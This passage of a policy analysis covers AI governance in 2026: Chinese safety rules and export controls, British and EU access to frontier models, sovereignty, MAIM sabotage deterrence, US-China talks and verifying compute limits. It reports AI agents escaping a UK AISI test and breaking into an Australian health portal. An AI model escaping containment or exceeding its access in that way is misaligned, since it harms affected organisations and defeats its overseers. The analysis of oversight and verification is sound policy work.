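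The framework is not binding, but in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Regulators still lack some of the tests they would need to do this. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre says China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

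China's rules for AI agents are getting stricter. A policy issued in May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and officials have started drafting a mandatory safety standard, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Anthropic wants independent monitors placed inside companies, which China has not proposed. Some Chinese testing takes place outside the government. The research group Concordia AI, which monitored 47 models from around the world, reported in July that frontier models could already find software flaws by themselves, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026).

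In August, about a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model got out of a UK AISI test environment. Chinese testers may have seen similar behaviour before the release, or may never have looked for it. China's regulators publish lists of registered services but not test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the state also runs secret tests for hacking or biological weapons.

### The export controls of October 2026

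On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive information, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export certain chip designs and some tools for finding software flaws. They would also need one for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any of three conditions:

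- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

As of October 20, no released Chinese model met the first condition. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models met the second condition, including Kimi K3 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

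A Chinese model can have more than 2 trillion weights and still need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because developers short of chips often design models to use only a small part of the network at a time. As its name indicates, the Qwen model has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 95 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²), or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of weights is therefore a better way to identify large Chinese models than computing power, although a developer could stay just below 2 trillion to avoid the rule.

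Officials would have the most discretion over the third condition. The draft doesn't name a body to rank models, and ChinaTalk's reading is that a model could qualify on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. So a model that ranks high on one narrow test might need a licence.

The ministries would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and APIs. A Chinese company would need a licence to install such a model on servers abroad, but could get one automatically if it owned the servers. The Commerce Ministry set out these exceptions in answers reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In June, by contrast, Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

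The ministry also promised automatic licences for new open-source releases. Since the exemption covers only what is already public, a developer would presumably have to apply before publishing a large new model. That would give officials early notice, and they could tighten approval if they came to see open release as dangerous.

The controls were still a draft on November 20, but since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster. Beijing evidently didn't want people to think the draft would end open-weight AI.

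Even so, Chinese developers have become more cautious. In November, the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which may have been a response to the draft or just a decision to charge for what it used to give away.

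### Open weights as influence

Publishing model weights has been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad. Chan told Congress that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Martin reports that analysts see open release partly as an attempt to influence technical standards. In his September article, Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good".

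Beijing can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, so open weights give it less leverage than Washington has over customers of closed models. It might gain more if people who use Chinese models came to depend on Chinese updates, chips or cloud services. The Commerce Ministry has also promised to make technology exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, and Beijing could later withdraw that benefit.

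Open release also helps people China does not want to help. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. As Chinese models get better at hacking, Beijing will find it harder to gain influence by publishing them while keeping their hacking abilities away from attackers.

### Two kinds of control

| | United States | China |
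|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Voluntary testing | Compulsory assessment and registration for most chatbots |
| Focus of known tests | Hacking, biology and chemistry | Mostly political and other unlawful content |
| Models used only inside a company | No general duty to report them | Outside the 2023 measures |
| Foreign use over the internet | Treated as an export once, in June 2026 | Not an export under the draft |
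| Open-weight models | No licence needed to publish | Automatic licences planned for the largest |

Both governments want to see what their companies build and to keep some of it from foreigners. China has stronger legal powers, and its companies have less room to resist. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one of two courts, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to sue its government. However, a government can have the power to inspect a model without knowing what to test. Although the American government has to ask for access, public evidence suggests it knows more about how well its companies' models can hack than the Chinese government knows about its own companies' models.

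The two governments also fear somewhat different things. Chen warned first about hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours and threaten China's political system, and second about hacking. The legal scholar Henry Gao, cited in 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, takes this to mean that Beijing sees AI safety more as a contest with adversaries than as a shared task. Gao's reading may understate Beijing's worry about runaway AI, which has appeared in official frameworks since 2024. But the newest framework also lists supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk of AI, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. Beijing therefore treats the chip controls that Washington uses to protect its lead as one of the dangers that AI safety policy has to address.

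## What can countries without leading models do?

American and Chinese officials can put pressure on the frontier developers in their own countries. Most other governments rely on foreign companies for the best models, and a foreign government can cut off their access. Yet they face much the same dangers as the United States and China. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and accessed files. Australian officials disclosed the breach on September 23, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia had little influence over how OpenAI built or contained the agent.

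These governments want early access to foreign models so they can learn what the models can do and fix their own software before it is attacked. They also want some influence over how carefully developers work.

### Britain's early access

Britain has mostly relied on being useful to developers. UK AISI finds weaknesses they want to know about, so they have shown it models before release although no British law requires them to. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Mythos Preview. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that it had also been one of a handful to see Fable before release. By then the American order of June 12 had cut off Britain's testers along with everyone else.

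Britain lost early access again on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute explained in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

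On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." The official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than that test or American testers had already finished testing Astra.

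A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly that it was working closely with Washington and the companies, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety.

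The request concerned only who tests first, but the first round of testing can take up most of the time before a release. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before release and American testers use the 30 days that Trump's June order allows, British testers have ten days left. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. That is a fair reason for going first, but the policy also keeps the larger British team waiting. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

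The White House then reversed its decision, the Telegraph reported on October 11 (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI had kept its early access. He said in a speech that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Neither government has published any terms for the arrangement.

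Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calls a British AI strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a British regulator that can compel developers to hand over models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a power would work against a reluctant company but would be much less effective against an American order to withhold the model, since the developer would probably obey Washington and keep the model out of Britain.

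Washington could also use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily. There is no evidence that the White House had this in mind. Segal worries that companies, too, could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or content moderation.

Britain needs less permission from others to speed up repairs to its own systems. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find and deal with more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and that the government's monitoring service had cut repair times from 50 days to eight. An attacker who learned of a flaw on the same day as the government would therefore have six fewer weeks to use it. Even a six-month-old model can find many such flaws.

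### Europe's wait for Mythos

The European Union wanted Mythos for defence. After weeks of lobbying, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The June order then complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain after Lutnick lifted the order.

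The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nine days after it released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, so ENISA had missed most of the period when hacking ability like Mythos Preview's was rare.

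The delay probably did less harm than that suggests. European computers received the same software fixes as American ones, and ENISA had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5 (La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*).

### What the EU can demand by law

Unlike Britain, the EU can require answers from AI developers. Its AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

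Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the EU can investigate AI developers. Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a developer to produce documents and other information showing whether it complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

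The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. It asked advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic got requests about the summer's break-ins because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. UK AISI would have had to rely on those documents.

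Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A ban could cost more, since a developer that earned 15 percent of its revenue in the EU would lose 3 percent of its annual revenue in about ten weeks off that market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam also expects that orders to stop using a system will hurt more than fines, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

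But a ban would also hurt European customers, while companies elsewhere kept using the model. The Commission's threat is therefore most believable when Europeans can still buy a similar model from another developer.

The Act also has much less power over a model that its developer doesn't offer in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1 in September. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches the open internet is hard to classify. An evaluation under Article 92 also doesn't give hospitals or power companies a model to repair their software.

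### The price of a sovereign model

A country with its own frontier model would not have to ask anyone for access. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It distinguishes a country's AI power, which includes all the computing power it can use, from its sovereignty, which is the share of that computing power the country itself controls. The paper applies the same test to frontier models. Timothy Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory, and Asmeret Naugle works at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government.

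Suppose a country owns 10 units of computing power and rents 30 abroad. It has 40 units in total, and its sovereignty, the share it owns, is 25 percent. For the same money, it could have built 15 units at home and rented none, for a sovereignty of 100 percent. If a foreign government cuts off the rented units, the country drops from 40 units to 10. Even so, renting gives it more computing power on average unless the chance of a cutoff is above 83 percent. The average is a poor guide if a cutoff is most likely in a crisis, when the country needs its computers most. These figures are invented, since Clancy and Naugle's model is qualitative and doesn't estimate any real country's position.

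The model is more useful for identifying bottlenecks in national plans. AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which take different amounts of time to supply. A government that buys chips quickly may have to leave them idle until it gets a grid connection. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to level off when one of these runs short, although foreign supplies can postpone that. They also point out that Iran has targeted data centres with drones, so a country that puts its national AI model in one or two large buildings gives an enemy a target.

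Britain is investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £1.1 billion for hardware and £500 million for British AI companies. Together, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about £1.6 billion every 30 hours in 2026.

A single training run is more affordable than this comparison implies. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, as Jared Kaplan's statement in December suggests, a run takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Several European countries could easily share that cost. They would have more trouble finding the methods, which developers keep secret, and paying for the experiments that come before a successful run. They would also have to train a new model every few months, or theirs would soon be no better than one they could download for free.

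Segal doubts that AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers, and thinks they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Pooling resources would not quickly solve the shortage of chips. By his figures for May 2025, the combined AI computing power of all countries except the United States and China was less than China's.

A cheaper option is to run a Chinese open-weight model on domestic computers. That would be good enough for most office work but not for the hardest hacking and codebreaking, and the country would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

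### Machines and memory

Segal notes that some middle powers hope to lead in one part of the supply chain instead. The Netherlands already does, thanks to ASML. In theory, the Dutch government could ask for early access to American models in return for continued sales of ASML's machines.

The demand would be risky. Refusing to sell would first hurt ASML and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who have done nothing to keep AI models from the Dutch. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. And a refusal would work slowly, since chip plants would keep running the machines they have, whereas Lutnick's letter cut off Fable's users in less than five hours.

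South Korea could act faster, because every new AI chip needs new memory. But it relies on American troops for its defence, so a threat against American companies would be hard to believe. Controlling an input is probably more useful for getting consulted than for forcing others to hand over a model.

### Acting together

Countries can share the cost of testing more easily than the cost of a model. UK AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya, Singapore and the United States (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). In May 2026, UK AISI also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. A small institute can use tests written by British staff and spend its time on local problems, such as how a model behaves in the local language. But shared tests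 don't provide access to the models. McBride adds that Washington could see a British-led network that relies on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Governments have had some success in getting companies to sign safety commitments. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

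The alerts are the most useful part for countries without leading models, if companies send them quickly. Australians learned of the break-in at their health portal three months after it happened. Two of the three companies with the strongest models signed even though the US government did not join. Developers can therefore accept some duties to foreigners without waiting for their government, but they can also drop those duties without penalty.

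On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. OpenAI and Anthropic had urged governments to work together at the Security Council in September. The main obstacle is Trump, who dismissed worldwide AI regulation that month as a "globalist scheme". China speaks in favour of global governance, but neither China nor the United States has agreed to let outsiders inspect its developers' unreleased models. Other governments could write common rules without them for any company that wants to sell in their markets. Acting as a group would give these countries more bargaining power than each has alone, but not over models that a developer does not offer abroad.

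## What would a rival do if it were being overtaken?

The case for racing assumes that rivals will let the leader finish. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was months away from AI that could dominate them, they could try to wreck the project, or bargain for limits while they still had leverage. American leaders would have the same choices if China pulled ahead.

### Why a state might strike before it falls behind

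Analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, as Rendall and colleagues note. A state that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer to fight now, even if nobody is about to attack it. Political scientists call this preventive war.

A state being overtaken might go to war even though a deal that avoided the damage of war should suit both sides better. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was strong enough to break it. James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it to AI, and think preventive war is most plausible when a leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

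The weaker state can roughly calculate whether to attack the leader's project. Let D be the harm it would suffer if the leader dominated it, q the chance that the project would lead to domination, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and C the state's expected losses from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if C is less than s × q × D.

Suppose the weaker state counts domination as a loss of 100 points and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If an attack carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss from attacking, C, is 10 points. If the attack has a 30 percent chance of working, it is worthwhile only when q, the chance of domination, is above one third. A government that put that chance at 10 percent would leave the project alone, while one that put it at 60 percent would attack.

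Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would go that far. Most officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, so their estimate of q is probably low. An attack might also fail, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did risk nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively.

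### A proposal to deter racing by sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a way to turn this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called the proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and each state would hold back because it expected this.

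"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that a rival has reason to sabotage a leader's superintelligence project whether or not the leader can control the result. If the leader keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Sabotage could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move to open attacks on power supplies and finally to bombing data centres. To keep a dispute from escalating into general war, the paper recommends that states explain these steps to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy.

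The threat works only if a rival can do four things.

A rival would try to see what the project was doing. A data centre is hard to hide, but satellites can't show the work inside it. Spies can learn more, especially if OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is as weak against state hackers as the Financial Times reported. Better security would protect the companies' model weights from theft, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to know what they were building.

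A rival would try to judge how close the leading project was to dominance. The proposal's main threshold for an intolerable project is fully automated AI research, but that would be hard to identify in practice. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much research there had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have less information, so the rival could easily attack too early or notice too late.

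A rival could try to stop the leader through sabotage, which has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. AI developers keep copies of their models and can move work between data centres, so a cyberattack might delay them by weeks. Still, delay matters more in AI than it did against Iran. With an American lead of four to eight months, a six-month setback could let China draw level.

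A rival that wanted to avoid escalation would be safer using hidden sabotage than bombing data centres, because a government whose data centres had been bombed would be under heavy pressure to hit back. But a developer might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary bug, in which case it wouldn't deter anyone.

### Critics and replies

Some critics think the proposal could be repaired. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, looked for changes that would make the proposal meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Timing is one of the main difficulties. If AI research speeds up sharply once it is automated, a rival that waits for clear evidence may have only weeks to respond, so states would have to agree on an earlier limit that they could recognise.

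Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can be sure of doing terrible damage in return. Neither is true of a training run. Under mutual assured destruction, a state also only has to refrain from using weapons it already has, whereas under MAIM it has to give up work it considers vital to its economy.

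Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear limits, that states can clarify them by talking, and that spies can find out a good deal about AI companies. They also argue that the alternative, an unrestrained race, would leave rivals with the same reasons for sabotage and no shared understanding of how far it might go.

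The last reply is the strongest, that governments will consider sabotage whether or not scholars recommend it, so rules that keep it limited are useful. But this doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would make anyone hold back. An American president who believed that winning the race would decide everything might respond to a Chinese threat by moving the data centres underground and working faster.

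Rendall and colleagues treat a rival's reaction as a cost of racing. They identify three risks for a country that races: a rival could overtake it, it could provoke a war, and its own AI could escape human control. War could break out even if nobody attacks a data centre. Governments can't count AI ability as they count missiles, so two of them may both expect to win a confrontation, and one may not know that the other has already broken into its networks. A state losing ground might also let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand", because it feared a disarming strike.

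They also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States builds a healthy lead and then gives up part of it to make AI safe. The plan requires China not to respond while the lead grows, and a future American government to slow down once it has won. China seems especially unlikely to hold back if its officials read Aschenbrenner, since he describes what American superintelligence could do to their nuclear forces.

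### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Reuters later described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

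Each side claimed to be talking from strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. These claims conflict, but each makes the talks easier to defend at home.

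Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists what the two countries agreed. The seventh point sets up an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording for this point but calls the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

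The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it shows how differently the two governments can describe the same conversation.

Xi and Trump also differed on limits for AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also say AI is valuable for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Other analysts thought the new working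 groups could still keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even between governments that agree on little else. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, as one broke into an Australian health portal in June, Beijing would have good reason to suspect the NSA. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help the ministry shut the agent out. The Chinese might not believe them, especially since they would give the same excuse for a real American operation. The United States would therefore probably also have to hand over technical evidence.

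Neither government has published a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, as well as alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option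 to contain chip row*.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The second promise is much weaker because it would allow a general to order an attack in which a thousand drones choose their own targets, with no human involved in most of the decisions.

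China's published accounts contain neither promise. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but he doesn't mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither account mentions the incident channel. VOA confirmed that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

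Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, and Beijing may have had its own reasons for leaving it out. Or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more definite. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower promise but one that officials can look up.

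Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. He thinks China and the United States need to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. The American army has the same incentive, so each side would be giving up faster decisions in reliance on an unwritten promise.

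Back in Washington on November 20, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards and that "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan takes this to mean that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept that arrangement for long unless it gets something else in return, such as chips. Officials expect a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

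### What a stronger agreement would have to verify

If the two governments went further and agreed to limit the size of the models each could train, or to test every powerful model before anyone used it, each would want to check that the other complied. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, what they have been computing, and which models are in use.

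Chips are the easiest to check, since they are physical objects and only a few factories make the best ones. But the count has to be very accurate. If a country had a million chips like Nvidia's H100 and inspectors counted them to within 5 percent, they could miss 50,000. About 32,000 are enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, and would draw roughly 45 megawatts with their cooling. Satellites can spot a building that uses that much power, but many ordinary data centres use as much or more.

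Checking a training run is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, a short code that changes completely if the weights change. The developer keeps its data, its code and regular copies of the model. Inspectors pick two successive copies at random and rerun the training from the first to see whether it produces the second. If it does, and the fingerprints match, the developer did the training it declared.

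Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of the work. If a developer used 1 percent of its declared chip time for forbidden work, and each random check caught any such work in the period it covered, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method can't find work on undeclared chips, so it depends on an accurate chip count. Someone also has to re-run the training without stealing the model, which probably requires a secure site that both countries trust.

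| What to check | Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, satellite images, inspections on site | Governments already use the first two | Smuggling and secret production |
| Location of chips | Signals that show roughly where a chip is | Early products | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Training runs | Fingerprints of weights and partial re-runs | Research | Misses undeclared chips |
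| Data centre activity | Monitoring devices attached to chips or cables | Mostly designs | Each side may suspect the device of spying |
| Models in use | Tests, plus proof that the tested model is the one running | Tests are routine, proof is not | Models that stay inside a company or an army |
| All of these | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Available now | Dangerous for the witness in an authoritarian state |

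*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent verification approaches, so cheating that got past one might still be caught by another. But many of the tools did not exist yet, or nobody had tested them against a determined opponent. The two governments could start counting chips fairly soon if they wanted to, but a reliable check on training would take years to develop.

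Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If governments had capped training in 2023 at the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4, DeepSeek could still have trained R1, a better model, with a fifth of that amount. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty could therefore delay superintelligence, but its limits would have to fall every year.

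The Shenzhen understanding would be even harder to verify. An inspector could check that a drone's control software requires an officer to press a button before the drone fires, but the army could remove that step an hour after the inspector left. Even if the army kept it, nobody outside the command post could tell whether the officer was thinking before pressing the button.

Some cooperation needs no verification. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet warhead that was stolen or set off by accident would also have endangered Americans. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason, and the exchange on testing that Bessent described could be a start. Unlike the locks, though, these methods could also increase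 a rival's military power, because an army would use AI much more widely if it could rely on it to follow orders.

### Why a rival cares about oversight at home

Both deterrence and agreement require a government to know what its own companies are doing. If Beijing warned that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, the president could respect the warning only if officials could tell when an American company was close to achieving it and could stop the company. In 2026 they can't count on either, since Trump's June order is voluntary and may miss models that a company keeps for its own researchers. China's 2023 rules may also miss such models.

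The incident channel has the same weakness, because the White House can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the company hasn't noticed the escape or hasn't reported it. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, would give officials information to pass on, although an agent could do a lot of damage in three days.

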